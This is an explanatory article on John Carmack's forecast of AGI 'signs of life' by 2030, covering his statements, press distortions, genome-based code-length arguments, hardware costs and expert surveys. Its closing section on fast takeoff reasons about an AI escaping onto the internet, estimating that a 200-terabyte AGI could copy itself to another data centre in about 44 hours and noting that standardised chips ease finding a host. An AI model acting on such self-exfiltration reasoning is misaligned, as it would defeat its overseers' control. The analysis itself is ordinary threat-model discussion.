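# John Carmack's Estimate of a 55–60% Chance of Early AGI by 2030

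## What exactly did Carmack predict?

John Carmack is an American programmer who became known for the video games *Doom* and *Quake*. In August 2022, in a five-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he put the chance of "signs of life" of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030 at 55 to 60%. AGI means AI that can learn and do any intellectual task a human can. Carmack's threshold was well short of finished AGI, something like a machine that learns the way a toddler does. Much of the press coverage missed this distinction.

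Carmack co-founded the games company id Software in 1991. He ran a small rocket company, Armadillo Aerospace, from 2000 to 2013, then became chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual-reality firm that Facebook (now Meta) bought for $2 billion in 2014. In *Exclusive Q&A*, an early 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, he described spending a week alone, about four years earlier, rebuilding the basics of machine learning from scratch. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI then tried to hire him. He asked Sutskever for a reading list instead and worked through its 40 or so papers.

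In November 2019 Carmack cut his Oculus job down to a consulting role, which Engadget's *John Carmack takes a step back at Oculus* (2019) quoted him as saying would take "a modest slice of my time". He announced that he would work on AGI. His second choice of project, according to Road to VR, was cheap nuclear fission. He planned to work from home at his own expense, in the style of a "Victorian Gentleman Scientist". He paid for the work himself until August 2022, when his company Keen Technologies raised $20 million in a round led by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Carmack could have funded the company himself, but Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022) quoted him as wanting the discipline that comes with other people's money. He left Meta that December. Keen was tiny in early 2023, when Dallas Innovates'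 *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* listed one engineer and Carmack's brother, who handled the finances.

### The statements in order

Carmack did not give a probability at first. In 2019 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there would potentially be "clear signs" of AGI "maybe as soon as a decade from now", according to UploadVR's transcription in *The 5 Most Interesting Things John Carmack Told Joe Rogan*.

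Carmack gave the 50% estimate soon afterwards, probably in late 2019 or 2020, though the exact date is unclear. In August 2022 he said he had given it "a couple of years ago", but in early 2023 he said "three or four years ago". The Decoder's *John Carmack's general artificial intelligence startup gets $20 million* tied it to his November 2019 announcement. But the text of the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2019) includes no percentage or target year, only Carmack's belief that he had "a non-negligible chance of making a difference".

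On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, Carmack recalled the 50% estimate and said "I may be at 55, 60% now", citing "a little sense of acceleration" in the field. This was a loose remark. Earlier in the same conversation, while discussing self-driving cars, he had put the chance at 50%, a figure that also appears in a second transcript of the episode. He had also signed the term sheet for Keen's funding that week, and a founder who is raising money has some reason to sound hopeful.

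The *Dallas Innovates* interview followed on 2 February 2023, a date recorded in Climateer Investing's *Far Beyond ChatGPT* (2023). In it, Carmack gave "maybe a 60% chance in 2030" and about 95% by 2050. He introduced the 60% by saying that he had not changed his prediction, or had at most "slightly bumped it up" since the original 50%, so he was probably describing the same small increase as on the podcast, not a new one.

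Carmack made his last statement of this period on 25 September 2023, when he announced a partnership with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the results of its actions). "We are six, seven, eight years out from something really big and important", he said, as quoted by Thubron in *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*. That means between autumn 2029 and autumn 2031. On the podcast a year earlier he had spoken of eight years, which also gives 2030, so his expected date had not changed. He gave no percentage this time. The official announcement, *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), came from Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton is chief scientific advisor. It gave the aim as "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", including "AGI signs of life". This was a goal for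 one small team, whereas Carmack's percentages were about the whole world.

### What counts as a sign of life

Carmack used three different thresholds in these conversations, and only some of them go with the numbers.

The lowest is the equivalent of a "learning disabled toddler", which Carmack described when Fridman asked what signs of life would look like. It can still enjoy a favourite TV show and video game and can learn "in some appreciably human-like way". He thought the rest would be "a done deal" from there. Engineers, cognitive scientists and specialists in child development could all work on such a system. Unlike a child's teachers, they could restore it to an earlier state after training that went badly, or try two kinds of training side by side and keep the better version.

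Carmack admired the AI of 2022 but called it "not close to a being". One of his examples was Gato, a DeepMind model that could play Atari games and do many other tasks. He objected that Gato had no desire of its own to play, and that it had learned the games from other systems, each trained on a reward that somebody had written by hand for that game. So a wide range of skills would not meet his threshold if a system had acquired them this way. Commercial success would not meet it either, since he expected narrow AI, built for one kind of task at a time, to create "probably trillions of dollars of value" without being AGI.

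In the 2023 interview he described the threshold differently, as a being running on computers "that most people recognize as intelligent and conscious" and roughly on a level with humans. This sounds far more demanding than a toddler. It also depends on public opinion, although Carmack had said on the podcast that he did not care whether doubters believed it. But later in the same interview he returned to the toddler, which he again called conscious and which "can't even do multiplication". He probably meant the same thing throughout, a humanlike being with very modest abilities, but a reader could fairly hold him to the stricter 2023 wording.

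Carmack pictures mature AGI as a universal remote worker that could do any job a person does through a computer. A customer could order several from a website in the morning and meet them on Zoom the same day. Carmack gave no probability for this, and the closest he came to a date was a hypothetical in early 2023 that began "if 10 years from now". His 55 to 60% estimate is for signs of life. The remote worker would come later, after a period of education and engineering.

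The date is a smaller ambiguity. Carmack said "in 2030" both times, while most people who repeat the estimate write "by 2030". Read literally, "in 2030" would put most of the probability on a single year, which makes little sense next to his figure of 95% for 2050. He must have meant the cumulative chance that early AGI will exist by the start or end of 2030. But near the end of the 2023 interview he called it "very likely" that "this" would happen "in the 2030s", which fits badly with that reading, because a 60% chance before 2031 leaves at most 40% for the rest of the decade. He may have been counting 2030 itself, or using "this" to mean full AGI, but he did not say.

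### How the press changed it

Carmack's claim combined a probability, a low threshold, a rough date, and the word "somewhere", meaning that anyone might reach the threshold. Most retellings left out at least one of these.

*Dallas Innovates*, which had the best access to Carmack, left the word "somewhere" out of his forecast. Its profile gave a 60% chance that "the effort will have initial success by 2030", which reads as a forecast about Keen. But in the accompanying interview, Carmack rated his own chances at "a couple percent" and said of his research that "it probably won't" pan out. The magazine's earlier report on the funding round had described the podcast remarks as a belief that AGI was less than a decade "from entering the market", which is closer to AGI that can do a remote worker's job than to AGI at a toddler's level.

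Business Insider dropped the probability and reported that Carmack said AGI "will be achieved by the 2030s". Futurism wrote that he believed humanity was "on the cusp" of it. After the event with Sutton, coverage also dropped the distinction between a prototype and full AGI. The headline of Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) gave the goal as AGI itself, though the article quoted the more modest aim of a prototype. TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized* went furthest, giving 2030 as the date for fully realised AGI. TweakTown and Thubron both drew on a report in *The Register*, but TweakTown wrote that Sutton considered AGI feasible with current technology, while Thubron wrote that he considered it infeasible.

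### What the numbers imply

If we assume for simplicity that signs of life have the same chance *p* of appearing each year until they do, we can check the percentages against each other. The chance that they have not appeared after *T* years is then (1 − *p*)^*T*.

Take the two figures of February 2023. From then to the end of 2030 is 7.9 years, and a 60% chance of success leaves a 40% chance of nothing:

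(1 − *p*)^7.9 = 0.40, so *p* ≈ 11% a year.

To the end of 2050 is 27.9 years, and 95% leaves 5%:

(1 − *p*)^27.9 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 10% a year.

The two agree closely, which is mildly reassuring for numbers given off the cuff. Carmack would have little reason to be troubled if 2030 passed without early AGI. Of the 40 percentage points his figures leave after 2030, 35 fall before the end of 2050, so he could still give it an 87.5% chance of arriving in the following twenty years. The yearly chance does not rise, which is a little odd, since someone who feels the field speeding up should expect better odds in 2040 than in 2025 and end up above 95% by 2050. Carmack may have been leaving room for the problem to be harder than it looks, or may just have been picking round numbers.

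Under the same assumption, the ambiguity about the date changes the estimate by about five percentage points, the full width of Carmack's 2022 range. At 11% a year, a 60% chance by the end of 2030 is only about 55% by the start of that year.

The move from 50% to 55–60% looks small, and Carmack called it slight. But a forecast with a fixed deadline should drift downwards while nothing happens, because less time remains. Suppose he said 50% at the start of 2020, with eleven years to run. That works out at about 6% a year. By late August 2022 some 8.4 years remained, and the estimate should have fallen to

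1 − 0.5^(8.4/11) ≈ 41%.

An estimate of 55 to 60% is 14 to 19 points above that 41%, and it raises the yearly chance from about 6% to 9 or 10%. The uncertain date of the original statement makes little difference, since dating it to mid-2019 or mid-2020 gives 40% or 43% instead of 41%. By the same measure, even the 50% that Carmack repeated earlier in the podcast was an increase.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of AGI is the same each year. If in 2020 Carmack already thought AGI had almost no chance of arriving in the next two or three years, and placed most of the probability close to 2030, then the passing of those years to 2022 ruled out little of it, and his update really was just 5 to 10 points. The true change is probably somewhere between these two cases, meaning he became more optimistic by more than his figures suggest, but "I may be at" is too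 tentative to support a more exact estimate.

### A forecast that does have terms

Carmack has made a checkable prediction about self-driving cars. He bet Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, $10,000 that fully self-driving cars will be on sale or for hire by 1 January 2030. Atwood published the terms in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. The cars must meet level 5 of the SAE J3016 standard, the highest grade of driving automation, which the bet defines as handling every driving task under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. The passenger gets in, picks a destination and can then ignore the driving. The service must be commercially available in major cities, meaning any of the ten most populous in the United States. The loser will donate the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

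The two could still disagree about edge cases, such as a robotaxi that stays home in heavy snow, but they have agreed wording to refer to. The AGI estimate has no such wording, since Carmack never said which tests a toddler-level learner would have to pass or who would judge them. He also bet nothing on the percentage. He did connect the AGI forecast to the driving one, telling Fridman that if ordinary driving software fell short, an AGI showing signs of life would give engineers something they could "put through driver's ed". He didn't expect this to be necessary because he thought narrow systems would prove useful on the road well before then.

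## Why does Carmack think AGI needs so little code and so few new ideas?

Carmack told Fridman that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, not millions, because human DNA holds little information yet produces intelligent people, and because the best AI programs are already short. The claim matters a lot to him because he works almost alone. He told Dallas Innovates that "you literally cannot type enough in your remaining life" to rewrite Twitter, which he put at about 20 million lines, but one person could write 30,000.

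### From DNA to lines of code

Carmack concluded that the program for intelligence can't be very long because the instructions for growing a human brain take up only a small part of the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 MB. Carmack put it at under a gigabyte. He estimated that the brain's share is a "tiny slice" of that, about 40 MB, and added that the slice is "not tightly coded", so a good engineer could presumably fit the same instructions into less space.

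Carmack gave no source for the 40 MB, but it resembles an estimate that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had been making for years. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he later put it at 50 million bytes after compression, attributed half of that to the brain, and equated those 25 million bytes to a million lines of code.

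Compression alone can't produce numbers this low. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes Kurzweil as referring to lossless compression, which shrinks a file without discarding anything. But the best methods shrink a single copy of the genome by only about 25%, according to Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?*, which leaves about 580 MB. Storing only a person's differences from a reference genome saves over 99%, but then the reference holds nearly all the information.

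So 40 MB makes sense only as an estimate of how much DNA does something useful for the brain, and it is a reasonable one. It is about 5% of the genome, and comparisons between mammals suggest that natural selection preserves very roughly 5 to 10% of human DNA. The brain's share is hard to separate out because many of the same genes also work elsewhere in the body, and the 40 MB estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

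The larger problem is the conversion into code. At 40 bytes a line, which is typical,

40,000,000 ÷ 40 = 1,000,000 lines,

whereas 30,000 lines take up only

30,000 × 40 = 1,200,000 bytes, or 1.2 MB.

The brain's 40 MB of the genome therefore comes to about a million lines of code, over thirty times Carmack's forecast. The whole genome would come to 19 million lines, about as long as Twitter's code, which was his example of a program too big for one person. To reach 30,000 lines, he has to assume that 97% of the 40 MB is either padding or serves purposes an AGI doesn't have, such as keeping neurons alive. That may be true, but nobody has measured it. The genome argument sets a rough upper limit, and his estimate of "tens of thousands" of lines comes mostly from the precedent of short AI programs.

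### How long are real AI programs?

Carmack gave as examples OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He said each takes thousands of lines of code, "not even tens of thousands", on top of a large supporting framework. OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training code, so the best public test of his claim comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has spent years writing the smallest language-model programs he can.

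The shortest version is Karpathy's *microgpt* (February 2026), a single 200-line file that trains and runs a miniature GPT without any outside libraries. His older *nanoGPT* reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with about 300 lines for the model and 300 for the training loop. *llm.c* (Willison, 2024) describes another version that trains GPT-2 in C. The most complete is Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), which covers every stage of making a chatbot, from preparing text to a web page where people can talk to it.

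| Program | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| microgpt | 200 |
| nanoGPT | about 600 |
| llm.c | just over 1,000 |
| nanochat | 8,304 |
| Carmack's forecast for AGI | tens of thousands |
| 40 MB of DNA, at 40 bytes a line | about 1 million |
| Twitter (Carmack's figure) | about 20 million |
| Chrome browser (Carmack's figure) | 20 to 30 million |

These counts support Carmack. A 30,000-line AGI could include all of nanochat and have more than twice nanochat's length left for whatever is still missing.

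They also omit a lot. nanochat runs on PyTorch, a much larger machine-learning library, and needs 2,004 lines just to list the outside software it depends on. microgpt needs no library, and Karpathy says everything beyond its 200 lines "is just efficiency". Plain Python is fast enough for microgpt, which has 4,192 parameters and learns to invent plausible first names, but nobody could train GPT-3 that way. Carmack himself told the Lex Fridman Podcast that loops in plain Python can run thousands of times slower than the same work on a graphics chip (GPU), potentially a million times. Karpathy says a commercial model adds trillions of words of filtered text, specialised GPU code, months on thousands of chips, further training on conversations, and software to serve millions of users, but that none of this changes the core algorithm.

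Most of what a chatbot can do comes from its parameters, which the line count also excludes. The nanochat code is a third of a megabyte. Karpathy's $800 version of the model has 1.9 billion parameters, which take up 3.8 GB at two bytes each, about 11,000 times as much as the code. The training text is around 180 GB. Even so, the model only outperforms GPT-2, and Karpathy concedes that it falls "dramatically short" of models like GPT-5.

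Carmack's forecast is about the length of the program that does the learning. He said the code for AGI would fit on a thumb drive, but that a thief who stole it would still need the right data centre and a "life experience curriculum" to train the system.

### Can a small genome build a capable brain?

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, worked out how far the genome falls short of a wiring diagram. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 in all. To record where one connection goes, you have to pick one neuron out of 10^11, which takes log₂(10^11) ≈ 37 bits. A full list needs

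10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, could store its wiring as a list. Human genes must hold rules for growing the wiring instead, and Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". Such rules can be very short. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to specify a grid of any size.

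This fits Carmack's picture of a simple program that produces an enormous network. But Zador also argued that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Colts walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. If the genome encodes useful behaviour as well as a way of learning, that behaviour may partly explain why children learn so quickly, and a programmer who discards 97% of the genome as padding could lose something essential. Carmack could reply that humans are unusual because, as Zador acknowledges, they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

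Zador and three colleagues later tested the bottleneck on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They used a large "p-network" to do a task and a small "g-network" to represent the genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, and the g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The team trained the p-network on the task for a while, trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting connections, and used the g-network's output as the p-network's next starting point. After many rounds, they measured how well a p-network with connections generated by the g-network performed before any training, which corresponds to a newborn animal's ability before it has learned anything.

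On handwritten digits, a g-network with 1,973 parameters generated a p-network with 636,010, a 322-fold compression. The p-network immediately read 94% of digits correctly, compared with 98% after ordinary training and 10% from a random start. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was 79%. On small colour photographs, accuracy was 76% at 92-fold compression, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game *BeamRider*, the p-network played almost perfectly from the start even at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated running cheetah, the main result used only 4.9-fold compression. The compressed version ran normally, while uncompressed ones often tumbled or slid on their backs, and it adapted faster when the team raised gravity by 50%.

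The compressed networks started ahead but then learned no faster than others. The g-network for digits also did slightly worse than a random start when the team moved it to pictures of clothing, although one for photographs transferred well to house numbers. More importantly for Carmack, the g-network got its rules by copying networks that had already learned the task, so the compression saved storage but did not remove the need for that earlier learning.

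Later work has relaxed this design. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a version that stores a range of likely values for each connection and works better under heavy compression. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) drops the copying and trains the g-network directly on the task's errors. Its p-network was a chain of modules that had to store a stream of binary digits and output, for example, whether the last 40 contained an odd number of ones. When the links between modules were trained directly, the number of trained parameters grew in proportion to the length of the chain and the square of the module size. With a g-network, it stayed almost constant as the chain grew, and networks with small modules were less affected by random changes to their connections. These are all small tasks, and nobody knows how far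 the rules for a toddler's mind would compress.

### The cell, the culture and the search

The biologist PZ Myers called Kurzweil's version of the genome argument "awfully bad logic" in Gizmodo. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it and a body to grow in. According to Skepticblog, Myers and Kurzweil agree that nobody can reverse engineer the brain from DNA, but they still disagree about how much can be inferred about the brain's complexity from the genome's size. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, describe the genome as a compressed model of the organism that development decodes, which would make the decoding process as important as the genome itself.

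Computer science has an exact form of this worry. The length of the shortest program for a given result depends on the machine that runs it. Write *K*(cell) for the shortest instructions that work in a cell and *K*(computer) for the shortest that work on a computer. Then

*K*(computer) ≤ *K*(cell) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of a program that makes the computer imitate the cell. Carmack's argument needs *c* to be small. It might be, since the laws of physics are compact and the genome itself describes much of the cell's machinery. But a computer that simulated the chemistry of a growing embryo would be hopelessly slow. A practical AGI has to skip the chemistry, and the size of the genome puts no limit on how much code the shortcut needs.

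Culture is less of a problem for Carmack's argument. Children get their language and most of their knowledge from other people, but he counts that as education, not code. He also told Fridman that culture and language make the gap between animals and humans look wider than it is.

Another difficulty is that, by Zador's account, evolution produced the genome by searching over quadrillions of individuals and hundreds of millions of years. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) noted that nobody had managed to reproduce this as a systematic way of discovering powerful network designs. Karpathy is wary of taking inspiration from brains for this reason. "We're not actually running that process", he said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, because language models learn by imitating human text. But evolution is slow and inefficient,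 so Zador thinks an artificial version may be much faster. Human text also already contains a good deal of the knowledge that evolution and culture produced.

Even so, a short program can be very hard to find. There are 50^100, or about 10^170, ways to write 100 characters using 50 symbols. Researchers don't search blindly, but it still took the field decades to discover the techniques that Karpathy can now fit into 200 lines. The time it takes to find AGI depends much more on how many ideas are missing than on how long the code is.

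### Fewer than six insights

Carmack bets that fewer than six ideas are missing, and that each would probably fit on the back of an envelope. He also expects that people will look back and find clear antecedents for all of them in existing papers. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that researchers in the 1990s and earlier had abandoned clever ideas that failed when they tried them "with 12 neurons". By early 2023 he was following up this older work at Keen and thought he had a couple of plausible candidates.

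He has only hinted at what the insights are. He told Fridman that a living being learns throughout its life, and that long-term memory is "a big weird part of that puzzle". He also wanted a master reward that produces curiosity and goals and sits above the rewards for particular tasks. Of these three ideas, only the master reward is one he explicitly said might be among the half dozen insights. In 2023 he added that nobody had worked out how to combine the main kinds of machine learning, or how to join a model of the world to the ability to act in it. Karpathy also regards continual learning as missing. In the interview that Willison quoted, he said that you can't just tell today's agents something and expect them to remember it.

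Each of these is a problem, though, and may need several ideas to solve. Long-term memory could take four insights, or solving lifelong learning might solve it too. The count also depends on what qualifies as an insight. microgpt alone combines backpropagation, attention, residual connections, normalisation and an optimiser called Adam, each simple enough to write on the back of an envelope. So Carmack is betting that AGI needs about as many new ideas as a GPT did, which isn't unreasonable. Simple ideas can arrive quickly once computers are fast enough to show that they work. Adam dates from 2014, residual connections from 2015 and the transformer, the attention-based design behind GPT, from 2017.

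His probability is harder to square with the count. Suppose AGI needs exactly six insights, and each has the same chance *p* of arriving by the end of 2030, independently of the others. For a 60% chance of getting all six,

*p*^6 = 0.60, so *p* ≈ 0.92.

For a 55–60% chance of finding five insights, each would need about a 90% chance. Few people would put 92% on solving any particular open problem in eight years, and even at 80% each, which is still confident, the chance of getting all six is only 26%.

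But the insights probably aren't independent. More money, more researchers and faster chips help with all of them, and solving one may make another easy. Suppose there is a 65% chance that the remaining problems are the kind that current methods can solve, in which case each insight has a 98% chance of arriving in time. Otherwise, each has a 50% chance. Each insight then has an 81% chance overall. If the insights were independent, the chance of getting all six would be 29%, but in this example it is 58%, close to Carmack's figure. If the insights all arrived or all failed together, each would need only a 60% chance for the chance of getting all six to be 60%.

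Dependence between the insights can also make Carmack's timeline harder to meet. If each insight has to build on the one before, the field needs a new one about every 17 months from August 2022, and a single hard problem delays all the rest.

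## Why did Carmack expect this within a decade, but not a sudden takeoff?

Carmack couldn't say when anyone would find the missing insights, so he based his date largely on computing power and on the direction of other people's forecasts. He expected the first AGI to need thousands of expensive chips and therefore to spread slowly. He thought this would leave time to deal with safety after a toddler-level system appeared.

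### Is there enough hardware?

Carmack started from two common figures for the human brain, 86 billion neurons and up to 100 trillion connections. Speaking to Dallas Innovates, he compared the connections with a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them (Carmack said 160 billion), so the brain is ahead by a factor of

100 trillion ÷ 175 billion ≈ 570.

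Carmack put the gap at about 500 and called even that "extremely pessimistic", because brains are slow and sloppy and do many things that don't matter much. He had also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that programmers could imitate parts of the brain's sensory processing with fewer parameters than the number of connections would suggest. He expected good enough hardware to be fairly common within ten years.

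A count of parameters tells you how much memory a system needs, but not how fast it has to calculate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated the speed after consulting more than 30 experts. The main method counts signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a typical neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal gives a range of

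10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. The range is wide because neuroscientists don't know which details of the brain matter. Scaling up neural-network models of the retina, for example, gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

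The low firing rate supports Carmack's point about slowness. Chips have also improved a lot since 2020, when matching Carlsmith's middle figure required about ten Nvidia V100 chips, at $10,000 each. Figures from the research institute Epoch AI imply that one H100, a later Nvidia chip that cost about $26,000 in 2025, reaches 10^15 operations a second at its theoretical peak. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). That is 1.5 × 10^21 operations a second, which is above even Carlsmith's high figure.

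Memory is the tighter limit. At two bytes each, 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a network with one parameter per connection would fill 2,500 chips. Running it 30 times a second, the rate Carmack has in mind for real-time conversation, takes about two operations per parameter each time:

100 trillion × 2 × 30 = 6 × 10^15 operations per second.

Six H100s could do that much arithmetic, and the other 2,494 would be there for their memory. Once a chip has fetched a parameter from memory, it can use that parameter for many AIs with little extra time, which is why Carmack expected one installation to run a "clan" of 128 AIs together.

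Training a system takes more computation than running it, as Carlsmith stressed, because the system has to run a great many times before it performs well. But a program that learned as efficiently as a child would need only about 10^23 operations to match a three-year-old, assuming a brain performs 10^15 a second. The largest data centre could do that many in about a minute at peak speed. Actual training would take longer because each experience has to build on earlier ones, and nobody has such a program. Still, unless Carlsmith's middle figure is far too low, hardware no longer prevents researchers from reaching signs of life, and Carmack's hardware forecast came true early.

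### From $1,000 an hour to $1

Carmack guessed that an AGI running on thousands of GPUs might cost $1,000 an hour at first, so only businesses with important decisions to make would hire one. He was "completely confident" of a thousandfold improvement over the next couple of decades, which would bring the price down to $1 an hour. People could then have an entourage of AIs helping with whatever they liked.

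The starting price depends mostly on how many AIs share the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, 2,500 of them cost about $5,900 an hour, or $46 for each member of a clan of 128. But sharing only works if every member uses the same parameters. Carmack wants an AGI that learns throughout its life, and if each member learned separately, their parameters would diverge and each would need its own 2,500 chips. His $1,000 lies between the $46 shared price and the $5,900 unshared price.

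A thousandfold gain is almost exactly ten doublings, so over 20 years it requires one every two years. Measured trends have been faster:

| What improves | Measured rate | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Carmack's forecast | doubles every 2 years | 20 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | doubles every 1.7 years | 17 years |
| Price of text from mid-tier models | halves every 1.55 years | 15 years |
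| Price of text from economy models | halves every 1.10 years | 11 years |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | falls 5 to 10 times a year | 3 to 4 years |

The chip figure comes from Epoch AI and covers 2023 to 2025. Given its margin of error, the thousandfold gain would be 14 to 23 years away. The text prices come from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). The benchmark prices come from *The Price of Progress* (2025) and reflect better software and market forces as well as better chips.

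The last row most closely matches Carmack's question of how quickly an AGI would get cheaper once built. It suggests that two decades is too cautious an estimate. But it describes models that companies have learned to shrink, and an AGI might be harder to shrink. Du also found no clear fall in the price of flagship models, because those that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord complained that the familiar graphs of how long a task AI agents can complete leave out what the work costs. The first AGI would also be a flagship model, so it is plausible that it would start out expensive, as Carmack expects, even though the prices of lower-tier models have collapsed.

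Prices also depend on what customers are willing to pay. In March, renting an H100 cost almost 40% more than the $1.70 an hour it had cost the previous October, although the chip was more than three years old and better ones were on sale. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported the opposite. If an AI remote worker were worth $50 an hour to employers, its owner would have little reason to charge $1 until competitors had enough chips to offer the same thing.

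### Were expert forecasts falling?

Carmack told Fridman that ten years earlier many experts would have called AGI impossible or centuries away, and that the median guess would have been 50 to 70 years. The guesses had been "coming down", so his own estimate of eight years was optimistic but not crazy. He also thought experts put the date too late because each one pictures solving all the problems alone and forgets the thousands of other people in the field.

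Surveys from the time support him less than he assumed. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers when machines would have an even chance of being able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers fell around 2040 to 2050, roughly 30 to 40 years later.

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that questions authors at leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2016, the combined answers gave an even chance by 2061. In the summer of 2022, while Carmack was recording the podcast, 738 researchers gave 2060, only one year earlier. In autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers gave 2047, so most of the big fall in estimates that Carmack described came after the podcast.

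AI Impacts also asked when machines could be built to do any *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Respondents as a group gave this a 50% chance by 2164 in the 2022 survey and by 2116 in the 2023 survey. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, but the 2023 answers are 69 years apart, so neither deserves much weight.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent large panel, surveyed in April and May. Its strict definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. An AGI at Carmack's $1,000 an hour would meet this limit only if the people it replaced cost at least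 $200 an hour.

The panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, an even chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047. Most reports quote only the second half of the experts' answer. Put together, the halves give roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050,

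against Carmack's 95% for the same year. He was forecasting something much easier, though. None of these surveys asks about signs of life, and the panel's AGI is close to his universal remote worker. A panellist could expect a toddler-level learner in 2030 and still answer 2050, but would have to believe that its education takes twenty years, and Carmack expected that part to be straightforward.

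One result from the panel does support his view that experts are too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

AGI forecasts have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), which follows individual forecasters, found that their predicted dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. It also notes that a rational forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If past estimates moved earlier because experts had been too slow to react, today's estimates may already include the correction, and Carmack can't use the trend to justify subtracting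 a few more years.

### Why not a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability within days or months. Carmack doesn't believe in it, mainly because of how large computers work. He told Fridman that nobody can instantly get thousands of GPUs. Data centres take years to build, and he had heard of one where the engineers wired the network wrongly and spent a month redoing it. He called the idea that an AI could escape onto the internet and instantly take over other machines "clearly nonsense", because a computer can only open network connections at a limited rate, however intelligent the AI is. The AI would also depend on a particular chip and way of linking chips together, so it couldn't simply move elsewhere. Spread over a million phones, it might run at a thousandth of its normal speed.

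Carmack is still right that data centres take time to build. Epoch AI estimates about two years for a gigawatt one. But the first AGI won't have to wait for a new data centre, because companies have already built plenty. If a clan of 128 AIs shares 2,500 chips, a data centre with 1.5 million H100s could hold 600 clans, or 76,800 workers. If each AI needed all 2,500 chips to itself, the same data centre could still hold 600. The owner would have to stop whatever was already running there, but wouldn't have to build anything. A human expert also takes decades to train, whereas a company that has trained one AGI can copy it onto every suitable machine it owns and use spare chips to run some copies faster than real time.

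The network argument counts against a takeover in minutes, but few people's worries about takeoff depend on that speed. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a 200-terabyte AGI could copy itself to another site in about 44 hours. Finding a suitable site has also become easier. In the last quarter of 2025, two closely related Nvidia models, the GB200 and GB300, made up 79% of the AI chip spending that Epoch AI tracked, so software written for one large data centre has a fair chance of running in another.

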